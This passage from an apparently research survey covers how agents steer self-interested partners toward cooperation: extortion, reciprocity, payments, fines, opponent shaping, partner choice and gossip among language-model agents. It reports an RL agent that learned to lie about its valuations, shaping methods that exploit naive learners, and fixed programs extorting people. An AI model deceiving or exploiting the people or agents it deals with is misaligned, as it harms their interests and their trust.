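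Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, which measure the scores from the mutual-cooperation payoff instead. In the same notation,

3 − s_X = χ(3 − s_Y).

If cooperation breaks down, the generous player now bears the larger loss. One such strategy, with a factor of 3, always cooperates after mutual cooperation and cooperates with probability 13/22 after CD, 1/2 after DC and 2/11 after DD. The table gives long-run average scores, with the target's first.

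| Agent's strategy | Target always defects | Target always cooperates | Target's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | −2 |
| Generous, factor 3 | 2.23, 0.69 | 3, 3 | 0.77 |
| Extortionate, factor 3 | 1, 1 | 1.91, 3.73 | 0.91 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 2 |

Of the three strategies that give the target a positive incentive to cooperate, tit-for-tat gives the largest and generosity the smallest. But when Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations whose members tended to copy successful strategies, extortion died out and generosity took over, except in very small populations. Two extortioners who meet earn only the mutual-defection payoff, whereas two generous players earn the full reward for cooperation. These simulations tested which strategies become common, so they don't show that a lone generous agent would change a particular partner's behavior.

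### Extortion and the harm of retaliation

Extortion can also steer a self-interested agent. Press and Dyson simulated a learner that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its own score against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run, the extortioner ended up with 3.94, the highest score possible under the relation it enforced between the two players' scores, while the learner got 1.59. An experimenter who counted only the learner's cooperative moves could therefore mistake extortion for successful ethical steering.

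The extortioner's target earns more than it would from mutual defection, but less than the 3 it would have earned if the same agent had played tit-for-tat. With a factor of 3, extortion also lowers the combined score from 6 to 5.64. A test of ethical steering should therefore report what both sides earn as well as how often the target cooperates.

People often refuse such terms. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that participants withheld some cooperation, which cost them money but cost the extortioner more. Extortioners outscored each opponent but earned less than generous players. Refusal hurts the extortioner so much because, under the enforced relation, the extortioner loses χ points for each point the target gives up.

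Refusal may be less common when people know they face a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants knew that their opponent was a computer and played for longer. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. Press and Dyson had predicted that resisting would be futile against an opponent whose strategy cannot change. If so, a fixed program is well suited to extortion, and its designers have a financial reason to allow it.

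Even on equal terms, retaliation does harm. When a self-interested partner defects, the two agents together earn 5 if the ethical agent cooperates and 2 if it retaliates. An ethical agent that maximises total welfare one round at a time would therefore never retaliate. To see a reason to, it has to consider how its policy affects later rounds. If it always cooperates, the partner defects and they earn 5 per round, whereas if it plays tit-for-tat in a long game, the partner cooperates and they earn 6. The threat is justified only if the partner responds to it, because against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat reduces welfare from 5 to 2 in every round after the first.

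In groups, retaliation also harms bystanders. In the ten-agent public goods game, withholding 10 tokens lowers the payoff of each of the other nine agents by 3 tokens, including those who contributed everything. Fines, payments and leaving a bad partner avoid this because they affect one agent at a time.

### Tit-for-tat without a "cooperate" button

An agent in a grid world can't reciprocate just by copying its partner's last move, since moving left may be cooperative in one situation and selfish in another. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to such games. They first trained agents against copies of themselves, rewarding some for the sum of both players' points, which taught them a cooperative policy, and others for only their own points, which taught them a selfish one.

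The reciprocating agent begins with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner deviates from that policy, the agent simulates the game from that point, sometimes with the partner's actual move and sometimes with the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average score estimates how much the partner gained by deviating. The agent keeps a running total of these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly for k steps, with k just large enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

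Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that, with exact values and no noise, the partner's best reply is to cooperate whenever the agent is cooperating, provided that

V_C − V_D > d*/δ.

Here V_C and V_D are the partner's total future rewards under mutual cooperation and mutual defection, δ is the weight on the next step, and d* is the most the partner can gain from one deviation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, V_C − V_D is 2/(1 − δ) and d* is 2, so the condition becomes δ > 1/2, which is nearly identical to the condition for grim trigger.

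They tested the agent in Coins, a game in which two players on a 5-by-5 board get 1 point for each coin they pick up. When a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table gives the partner's average score.

| Agent | Partner cooperates | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | 109 |
| Reciprocates | 65 | 32 |
| Selfish | −56 | 2 |

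A partner earned 33 points more by cooperating with the reciprocating agent, but lost 41 points by cooperating with the cooperative one. Two reciprocating agents playing each other earned 63 points each. A version of grim trigger did no better than selfishness because it treated any departure from the exact cooperative policy as a betrayal, even a harmless one. Two of these agents earned only 2 points each. A conditional strategy should therefore judge a partner by how much the partner gains, not by whether it makes the expected move.

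These partners were fixed, but the researchers also trained a new selfish learner against each type of agent. It learned to take every coin when the agent always cooperated or was selfish, and to cooperate when the agent reciprocated. The reciprocating agent therefore steered the learner in the full sense, and it also earned more than a selfish agent would have.

The evidence from the second game, a version of Pong in which a player loses 2 points whenever the other scores, is weaker. In the summary, the partner scored 2.5 points more by cooperating with the reciprocating agent than by playing selfishly, but in the full results, cooperative and selfish partners both scored −4. Lerer and Peysakhovich couldn't repeat the teaching experiment in this game because training was unstable.

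The method also requires the agent to train in the game beforehand, simulate it during play and know what its partner is trying to earn. The two sides must also agree on what cooperation means, such as maximising the sum of their points. Still, the ability to reciprocate seems worth building in, since learners may not find it themselves. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's tests, two selfish learners that remembered the last round did not reliably learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though cooperative strategies such as tit-for-tat were available to them.

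### Language models as partners

Unlike the learner in Coins, a language-model agent has to infer from the record of past rounds that its partner reciprocates. Some models seem able to do this. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), language models played in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. The models performed about as well as the best of these strategies and responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy mid-match.

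An agent can notice its partner's behaviour without understanding what causes it. *SODE* (2026) includes written reasoning from Alibaba's Qwen3 model in games against zero-determinant strategies. The model often assumes that its opponent cooperates with some probability p, compares the expected payoffs for a single round, and concludes that it should defect. In a repeated game against a reciprocator, however, p depends on the model's own previous move. Retaliation can't correct this error, because it only lowers the model's estimate of p, and the one-round comparison favours defection for any value of p.

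Qwen3 doesn't always play this way. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents based on the 14-billion-parameter version kept cooperating when they met repeatedly and their group also competed with others. The agents had to write a plan and criticise it before moving, which may have made them think further ahead, but the rivalry between groups may also explain the cooperation.

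Other models cooperate so readily that reciprocity adds no benefit. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested GPT-4o in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player sees the other's move before choosing. GPT-4o usually cooperated, even when it moved second and had seen the other player defect. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it answered without reasoning, whether its prompt showed no past rounds or 80. However, the paper's main finding is that a longer record of past rounds makes language-model agents less cooperative, which is a problem for a strategy that relies on its partner remembering those rounds.

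Models that cooperate too readily also reciprocate poorly. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), agents exchange messages about which of them values a set of ten coins more, then propose how to divide it. An agent trained by reinforcement learning learned to lie about how much it valued the coins, and both GPT-5 nano and GPT OSS 120B accepted its false claims. GPT OSS 120B reasoned about arithmetic and didn't consider that its opponent might be lying. The researchers also wrote a tit-for-tat prompt for the game, which counts lying as defection and has the agent defect in the round after a lie. Another of their agents learned tit-for-tat through training in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

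An experimenter could test whether reciprocity itself steers a language model by recording tit-for-tat's moves in one game and replaying them to the same model in a new game, whatever the model does. The live and replayed partners would cooperate equally often, but only the live one would respond to the model's choices. If the model cooperated more with the live partner, the difference would be due to reciprocity. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) already tests models against 13 fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and random play. It finds that cooperation differs between developers and model generations, so the comparison would need repeating for each new model.

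## Payment, punishment and shaping how others learn

A reciprocating agent can reward or punish its partner only through its own moves in the game. An agent that can also hand over points or impose fines can change its partner's rewards directly. If the partner is still learning, the agent can also choose its behaviour to influence what the partner learns next.

### The price of cooperation

Suppose an ethical agent always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its partner earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so if the ethical agent pays it 2 for each cooperative move, cooperating becomes a best reply. The partner then earns 5 either way. The ethical agent is left with 1, which is more than the 0 it gets when exploited but no more than it would get from mutual defection.

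A selfish agent can buy cooperation for less. If it always defects, its partner earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so a payment of 1 is enough. The payer keeps 4 and the partner gets 1, the same as the partner would get under mutual defection.

The cost disappears if both sides commit to sharing. Willis and colleagues consider agreements in which each of two players keeps a share s of its reward and passes the rest to the other. With the payoffs above, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 for cooperating and 5s for defecting. An agent facing a defector gets 5(1 − s) for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperation is a best reply in both cases if

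3 ≥ 5s and 5(1 − s) ≥ 1.

The first condition is stricter and gives s ≤ 0.6, so each player must transfer at least 40% of its reward. In Willis and colleagues' own example, where defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5, the minimum is 25%. At the 40% rate, neither player loses by the agreement while both cooperate, since each gives 1.2 points and receives 1.2.

The agreement has to be binding, and a self-interested agent may refuse to sign it. If the ethical agent cooperates and is the only one to share its reward, it must give away two-thirds of it, which again leaves it with 1 point and its partner with 5.

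Paying a whole group is harder still. In the ten-agent public goods game with a multiplier of 3, a target loses 0.7 tokens for each token it contributes, while the payer gains only 0.3. To cover the losses of nine targets contributing 10 tokens each, the payer would have to pay 63 tokens, but its share of a full pool is only 30. Each contribution it pays for also benefits the other eight targets, who don't share the expense.

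Willis and colleagues show that the number of players matters less if each player affects few others. In one of their three-player dilemmas, a player's cooperation helps both of the others equally, and each player must transfer 40% of its reward. In another, cooperation helps only one other player, and 25% is enough if each player sends that share to the player whose choice affects the sender.

### Learning what to pay

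In these small games, the right payment can be calculated from the payoff table. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that have to learn what to pay. Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this because it credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same episode, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which may take many episodes.

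Their agent, called LIO, therefore learns its payments separately from its moves. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. The giver's incentive function, a neural network with parameters φ, takes the giver's observation and the others' actions and outputs a payment to each of the others, between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. Each recipient adds the payments to its reward from the game and takes an ordinary learning step, which changes its policy parameters from θ to θ′.
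3. The agents play another episode with their new policies, and the giver records its own reward from the game, J.
4. The giver adjusts φ to increase J, minus a charge for what it paid in the first episode.

The fourth step depends on the chain rule. With one recipient and one parameter on each side, it is

dJ/dφ = (dθ′/dφ) × (dJ/dθ′).

The first factor measures how a slightly different payment would have changed the recipient's new policy. The second measures how that policy change would have affected the giver's reward. With several recipients, the giver adds up the products.

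Yang and colleagues tested LIO in Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 points for leaving through the door, but only after another agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the maximum joint score of 9, while ordinary learners scored below zero. In Cleanup, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of agents trained centrally to maximise it. Late in training, however, the apple collector also paid a scripted partner that fired its cleaning beam but missed.

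Every agent in those groups could reward the others. When Yang and colleagues paired one LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded the learner for cooperating while defecting itself. The pair's joint reward was near −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection. This was the selfish bargain described above, and the LIO agent's objective favored it. The agent steered its partner successfully, but for an ethical agent, J would also need to include the partner's reward.

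### A planner that pays and then stops

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, gave the payer an ethical objective. Their planning agent doesn't play the game. It watches the learners' moves, can add up to 3 points to each learner's reward or subtract up to 3, and tries to maximise welfare, not counting its own payments. It does so by looking one learning step ahead and changing its parameters in proportion to

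Σ η_i (∇_p ∇_i V_i^p)ᵀ ∇_i V.

Here V is welfare, V_i^p is what the planner pays learner i, and η_i is that learner's step size. The symbols ∇_i and ∇_p stand for derivatives with respect to the learner's and the planner's parameters. The first factor shows how a change in payments would alter the learner's next step, and the second shows whether that step would raise welfare.

Two learners began with a 25% chance of cooperating and played 4,000 episodes. In the runs with a planner, Baumann and colleagues then switched the planner off and continued for another 4,000 episodes. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs.

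| Game | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In this Stag Hunt, cooperating is a best reply once the partner cooperates at least half the time. The learners started below that level and needed the planner to get past it, after which it was in each learner's own interest to keep cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each learner gained by defecting as soon as the payments stopped. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium in Chicken either, so the 53.8% was probably measured while cooperation was still declining.

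The planner needed to spend less as training went on. It first rewarded cooperation, but once cooperation was common it stopped those payments and kept only the penalties for defection, which it rarely had to apply. When the planner had to estimate the learners' expected rewards from play instead of calculating them exactly, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached only 61%, even though the planner paid out about four times as much.

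### Who does the punishing

A fine of 2 for defecting against a cooperator has the same effect on a target's best reply as a payment of 2 for cooperating. The advantage of a fine is that nobody pays anything while the target complies. But somebody has to be willing to impose it. If punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff while everyone benefits from the deterrence, each agent does best to leave it to the others, a problem called second-order free-riding.

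Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, found that learning agents cooperated only when punishing a defector gained the punisher points overall. Groups of five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs and could then punish. Punishing took 3 points from the target and 10 from the punisher, who got some points back if the target had defected. In one version the refund was 7, for a net loss of 3. No group learned to punish or to cooperate, even when punishers gained a better reputation and agents could choose partners by reputation. In the other version the refund was 12, for a net gain of 2, and every type of group learned to cooperate.

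The larger refund removed the incentive to free-ride. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the refund to letting punishers take a wrongdoer's property, but the wrongdoer lost only 3 points, so the environment supplied the other 9. Without those extra points, an ethical agent would have to bear the loss itself.

They also compared direct punishment, in which agents punish their own partners, with third-party punishment by agents outside the interaction. Groups with both kinds cooperated most but had the lowest total reward. Groups with only direct punishment cooperated somewhat less and had the highest total reward. The difference came largely from agents punishing cooperators, since the punisher and the punished agent together lost 13 points each time. Agents in the direct-punishment groups often did this early in training but learned to stop, while agents in the groups with both kinds kept doing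 it.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, avoid free-riding by building punishment into the agent as a fixed rule, so the agent doesn't decide whether to take the loss that comes with punishing. The agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would reduce the punisher's reward most. It fines the worst action in full and less harmful ones in proportion. It starts by punishing every defection, but punishes only a quarter of them if the fines aren't working, meaning that defections failed to fall in three of the last four periods.

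Groups made up entirely of punishing agents cooperated in a public goods game and in four grid worlds. In the public goods game, five agents each hold 1 token and the multiplier is 3, so an agent gains 0.4 by keeping its token instead of contributing it. If all four others fine a defector, each fine must exceed 0.1 to deter defection, but a lone punisher's fine must exceed 0.4. Tang and colleagues set the fine at 0.7, so one punisher is enough. They also tested a single punishing agent against other types. It fined ordinary learners less often as they began to cooperate, and it stopped fining opponents that defected regardless of what it did.

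The fixed rule doesn't make punishing worthwhile for the agent's owner. If four agents in a group of five punish, the fifth agent's owner could switch the rule off, avoid the losses from punishing and still benefit from the deterrence. Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents, by contrast, had their own incentive to fine others in Harvest.

### Shaping the next learning step

Payments and fines need a separate channel. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that an agent can influence a learner through ordinary moves if it takes the learner's next update into account. Their method is known as LOLA. An ordinary learner, which researchers call naive, changes its parameters θ₁ to increase its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where

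Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

is the step that a naive opponent is about to take. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) emphasises, the agent treats this step as a function of its own parameters, because its behaviour affects what the opponent finds rewarding. For small steps, the update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂].

The first term is the ordinary one. The second multiplies the agent's gain from a change in the opponent's parameters by the effect of the agent's own parameters on the direction in which the opponent learns.

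A small example shows how this produces reciprocity. In a long Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the target cooperates half the time at random. The agent cooperates with probability c after the target has cooperated and d after it has defected, and both start at one half. Working out the derivatives gives these forces on c and d:

| Parameter | Ordinary term | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
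| c, cooperation after cooperation | −0.75 | +10.5η |
| d, cooperation after defection | −0.75 | −14η |

A naive agent lowers c and d equally and learns to defect. If η is above about 0.07, a LOLA agent raises c and lowers d, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. The target learns to defect at first, but if the agent's overall rate of cooperation stays at one half, the target begins learning to cooperate once c exceeds d by about 0.43.

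Foerster and colleagues found the same pattern in full training. Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round, where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. LOLA also did better than a naive learner when they played each other, although both gained.

The full-information version of LOLA reads the opponent's parameters directly, which is rarely possible with another company's agent. In Coins, LOLA agents with this access took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Agents that had to infer the parameters from the opponent's moves took their own colour about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

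### What a shaper has to know about its target

LOLA also assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. Later methods make different assumptions or have other requirements. *LOQA* (2024) treats the opponent as a Q-learner, an agent that estimates the value of each action and favours the best. Model-free opponent shaping (MFOS) treats a series of training episodes as one long game and learns how its behaviour in early episodes affects the opponent in later ones.

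Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, set out to reduce these requirements. Their agent, the Reciprocator, estimates how much each of the target's actions raises or lowers its own expected reward, compared with what the target would do on average. It makes the same estimate for its own effect on the target, then keeps a running balance:

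new balance = old balance + target's effect on the agent − agent's effect on the target.

At each step, the agent receives a bonus equal to the old balance times its current effect on the target. If the target has helped the agent by 2 points on balance, helping the target by 1 earns the agent a bonus of 2. If the target has harmed the agent by 2, harming the target by 1 also earns a bonus of 2. Helpful actions therefore tend to bring the target more reward, whatever learning rule it uses.

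| Method | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Policy parameters, or an estimate from its moves; simple gradient learning |
| LIO | Observations, actions and rewards; reinforcement learning; a way to pay it |
| LOQA | A model of its policy; Q-learning |
| MFOS | Many training runs against it, each starting afresh |
| Reciprocator | Actions and rewards |

MFOS needs no access to the target's inner workings, but somebody must repeatedly reset the target to its untrained state, which a rival developer has no reason to allow. The Reciprocator is the easiest of these methods to use against an unfamiliar agent, but it still needs to see the target's rewards, which is a demanding requirement. Zhou and colleagues also let it observe the full state of the game.

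Opponent shaping has had little testing with language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes itself as the first investigation. It introduces ShapeLLM, a model-free method that uses structured prompts and turns one of two learning agents into a shaper. It reports that language-model agents can influence each other's learning through interaction alone. This matters for agents that continue training on their interactions, since a model with fixed weights takes no learning step that another agent could shape.

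### When influence becomes manipulation

These methods do not ensure a fair outcome. Zhou and colleagues ran the same naive learner against several kinds of agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives average rewards, where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection earns −2.

| Naive learner's opponent | Opponent's reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
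| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| MFOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

All three shapers left the learner better off than it was with another naive learner. With the Reciprocator, the two sides gained almost equally. With MFOS, the shaper gained 1.33 and the learner 0.10, a division much like extortion. In Coins, MFOS kept the learner from learning by reaching the coins first, rather than teaching it to cooperate. Zhou and colleagues warn that shaping may let developers with more computing power exploit agents with simpler learning rules.

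The Reciprocator isn't reliably ethical either. Once a naive learner cooperates predictably, its actions match the Reciprocator's predictions, so the balance stops growing and the bonus fades. The Reciprocator then starts to exploit the learner, the learner defects in response, and the bonus brings both back to cooperation.

A target's gain is therefore a weak test of whether influence is legitimate. Another useful test is whether the influence would still work if the target understood it. An open offer of payment would still work, and a threat to answer defection with defection works better when the target knows about it. MFOS, by contrast, depends on a learner that takes its opponent's behaviour as given. A learner that recognised the influence could hold out for better terms, as people did against extortionate programs.

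Openness isn't enough, though, because the selfish payer who defects and offers 1 point for cooperation can state its terms plainly. Yang and colleagues leave unresolved how to stop agents from misusing payments like this, and agents in their setup cannot refuse a payment. Fines raise a similar problem. In Tang and colleagues' work, agents count an action as defection if it reduces the punisher's own reward. This often identifies real defection in a social dilemma, but in a competitive game the punisher would fine a rival for playing well.

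## Choice of partners and reputation

Payments and fines change what a self-interested agent earns from a game. An agent that can choose its partners can also decide whether to play at all, so it can make defection less rewarding by leaving defectors for other partners.

### What a defector loses

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting always earns an agent 1 point more than cooperating. If an ethical agent plays only with agents that cooperated in their last game, a selfish agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 per round from this partner. If it defects, it earns 4 once and then nothing until the ethical agent plays with it again. Meanwhile, the ethical agent can earn 3 per round with another cooperator, whereas a tit-for-tat player stuck with a constant defector would earn 1.

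The threat of refusal depends on the selfish agent's alternatives. If everyone else defects, it can earn only 1 per round elsewhere, so it has a strong reason to keep the ethical agent as a partner. If it can find a new cooperator to exploit every round, it earns 4 per round and has no reason to change. Refusal then works only if other agents learn of the defection through the selfish agent's reputation and refuse too.

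Refusal can also produce more cooperative pairs without steering any agent. Suppose six agents always cooperate and six always defect. Under random pairing, about 23% of pairs consist of two cooperators. If cooperators pair only with each other, the share rises to 50%. The total payoff stays the same, because a pair of cooperators earns 6 and a pair of defectors earns 2, while two mixed pairs earn 4 each. Cooperators' average payoff rises from 1.36 to 3, and defectors' falls from 2.64 to 1. This counts as steering only if some defectors respond by cooperating.

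### Selfish learners that choose their partners

That response doesn't always require ethical agents. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained groups of learners with the payoffs above, rewarding each only for its own points. In each episode, every agent saw the latest move of all the others and picked one to play with, and the chosen agent couldn't refuse. When learners were instead paired at random, they soon began defecting and never stopped.

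Learners that chose their partners also defected at first, because they chose so poorly that a good record brought no benefit. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. Exploitation fell sharply from about episode 5,000, as agents learned to defect against known defectors. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and by 15,000 most agents played tit-for-tat. A test of ethical agents in this setting therefore needs a comparison group that also chooses its partners. Without one, researchers may attribute the effect of partner choice to ethics.

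The agents saw only one past move, which put those that enforced cooperation at a disadvantage. A tit-for-tat player that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself, so it was chosen less often as a partner. A defector could also restore its reputation with a single cooperative move. Midway through training, agents that always cooperated earned the most, because they benefited from the punishment of defectors without punishing any themselves.

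### When selection changes the direction of learning

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out mathematically when partner selection makes selfish learners more cooperative. In their model, an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. Each agent has its own probability of cooperating, whatever its partner does, so agents don't reciprocate. Under a rule called out-for-tat, two agents stay together only if both cooperate. Otherwise the learner draws a new partner at random. After a fixed number of rounds, the learner shifts its probability towards whichever action led to more reward.

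With two rounds, cooperating costs c each time. In exchange, an agent that cooperates in the first round keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and such a partner is more likely than a stranger to cooperate again. On average, this raises the next partner's cooperation rate by exactly the variance of cooperation rates in the population. Learning therefore favours cooperation if

b × variance > 2c.

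If all agents cooperate at the same rate, the variance is zero. A partner that has just cooperated is no better than a stranger, and the learners drift towards defection. The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so b must be more than 8c, though the paper states a looser requirement of 4c. Anastassacos and colleagues' payoffs correspond to b = 3 and c = 1, so two rounds would never be enough. Longer episodes relax the condition because a good partnership then lasts longer.

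The formula suggests that ethical agents could help simply by being different from the others. Suppose a share s of the population always cooperates and everyone else cooperates at rate q. The variance is then s(1 − s)(1 − q)². With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the values Russell and colleagues used in simulations, the variance must exceed 0.067 for cooperation to increase. If one agent in ten is ethical and the others cooperate 10% of the time, the variance is 0.073, so the others start to cooperate more. But they stop at about 14%, because the variance shrinks as they become more like the ethical agents. Even if half the population is ethical, the others stop at 48%. These figures assume two rounds and identical targets. Differences among the targets would add variance and could increase cooperation further.

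In the simulations, populations of 1,000 learners under out-for-tat split into a cooperating cluster and a defecting one. Rules that always kept pairs together, or always separated them, led to general defection. A higher learning rate helped when all agents started at 50%, because their behaviour then diverged by chance more quickly. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports a related effect without partner selection, in which selfish learners are more likely to escape universal defection if they learn at different speeds.

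### Selfish agents among moral ones

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) combined partner selection with ethical agents. They trained groups of 16 learners with the same payoffs that Anastassacos and colleagues used. The table gives the reward for one game for the selfish type and four prosocial types. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

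| Type | Reward | Move it favours | Partner it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | Defect | Cooperator |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + partner's payoff | Cooperate | Cooperator |
| Norm-following | −5 for defecting if the partner's last move was to cooperate; otherwise 0 | Cooperate with cooperators; no preference against defectors | Defector |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the payoffs ÷ their sum) | Match the partner | One whose move it can predict |
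| Kindness | 5 for cooperating; otherwise 0 | Cooperate | No preference |

Four antisocial types have the opposite aims: one minimises the total payoff, one earns 5 for defecting against a cooperator, one maximises inequality and one earns 5 for any defection. Each of the nine populations contained eight agents of one type and one of every other type, so only the mostly selfish population had more than one selfish agent.

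In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent looked at the others' latest moves, picked a partner and played one round. Each agent learned both how to choose partners and how to play from its own reward, which was either moral or selfish. Agents chose partners at random 10% of the time and moves at random 5% of the time. The researchers ran each population 20 times.

Selfish agents mostly defected in eight of the nine populations. Among utilitarians, they cooperated more at first, but their cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training. In the ninth population, which had eight equality agents, the selfish agent cooperated nearly 40% of the time. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents' own cooperation rate, which was also about 40%.

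That explanation is incomplete, because defecting still earns 1 point more than cooperating against a partner that cooperates 40% of the time regardless of what the other player does. A more likely cause is that equality agents have a reason to reciprocate. They get 1 if both players make the same choice and 0 otherwise, so they gain by cooperating with likely cooperators and defecting against likely defectors. Suppose they cooperate with probability p after seeing the selfish agent cooperate and q after seeing it defect. By cooperating, the selfish agent loses 1 point now and gains 3(p − q) in the next game, so it earns more overall if p exceeds q by more than a third. Utilitarian and kind agents don't have this reason to treat the two cases differently. Measuring p and q would test this explanation.

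The equality agents steered the selfish agent best, but their population didn't do best overall. It cooperated less than the other three mostly prosocial populations, and its equal outcomes came as often from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation. The mostly utilitarian and mostly kind populations reached about 70% cooperation and the highest total payoffs. Much of that cooperation came from the populations' makeup, since ten of the 16 agents in each had rewards that favoured cooperating. If those ten always cooperated and all agents played equally often, they would account for 62.5 percentage points of the 70%, and the other six would have cooperated only about 20% of the time.

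Norm-following agents fared worst. They almost always cooperated, but they preferred partners that defected and exploited them, because their reward penalised them only for defecting against cooperators. A norm-follower that moves at random 5% of the time defects by accident in 2.5% of games, which lowers its reward by an average of 0.125 per game when it plays with cooperators. Playing with defectors carried no risk of this penalty. In the population where norm-followers were the majority, two of the antisocial types earned especially high payoffs. Rewarding norm-followers for cooperating with cooperators, instead of penalising them for betraying cooperators, would have given them a reason to seek cooperators out.

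The mostly selfish population kept defecting, which is also puzzling because Anastassacos and colleagues' selfish learners had come to cooperate within 15,000 episodes. The other types may have made defection more profitable, since several of them cooperated with anyone. The learning rule may also have contributed, because it averaged over an agent's games in each episode. Extra invitations therefore gave an agent more experience but no larger total to maximise, which weakens the penalty for losing invitations.

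The evidence for steering here is therefore limited to one case, in which eight equality agents made one selfish agent more cooperative. Every other population had only one equality agent, and its selfish agents still mostly defected. The study didn't test populations in which equality agents made up more than one in 16 but less than half of the group.

### Gossip among language-model agents

These learners could see everyone's latest move, but agents in a large open system usually have to rely on reports. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) studies such reports in a donation game, where a donor can give up c so that a recipient gains b. The two agents then swap roles and move on to new partners. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never return the donation and can only tell the others what the donor did.

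Suppose donors give only to agents with no reported defections. A donor that gives pays c now and receives b in the next round, which is worth γb if γ is the weight on the next round. A donor that refuses saves c but gets nothing later. Giving is therefore worthwhile if

γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation can be sustained if agents value the next round only a third as much as the present one. But the game must have no known end, because otherwise agents would defect in the last round and therefore in every round before it. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, since good reports bring no benefit if nobody acts on them.

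In ALIGN, a system by Zhu and colleagues, the recipient broadcasts a message in one of five tones, from praise to severe criticism, and later donors see the accumulated messages. They tested eight language models, each prompted to pursue its own long-term interest. This gossip consistently improved cooperation in the donation game and similar games, in a longer dilemma with changing resources, and in a simulated market. A simple good-or-bad signal couldn't fully replace written messages.

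The models that reasoned at length tended to cooperate when reputation made it worthwhile and to defect otherwise, while ordinary chat models often cooperated even when they gained nothing from it. This qualifies Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' finding that reasoning models free-ride more. A model that works out the incentives is harder to influence by example but may be easier to influence through its reputation.

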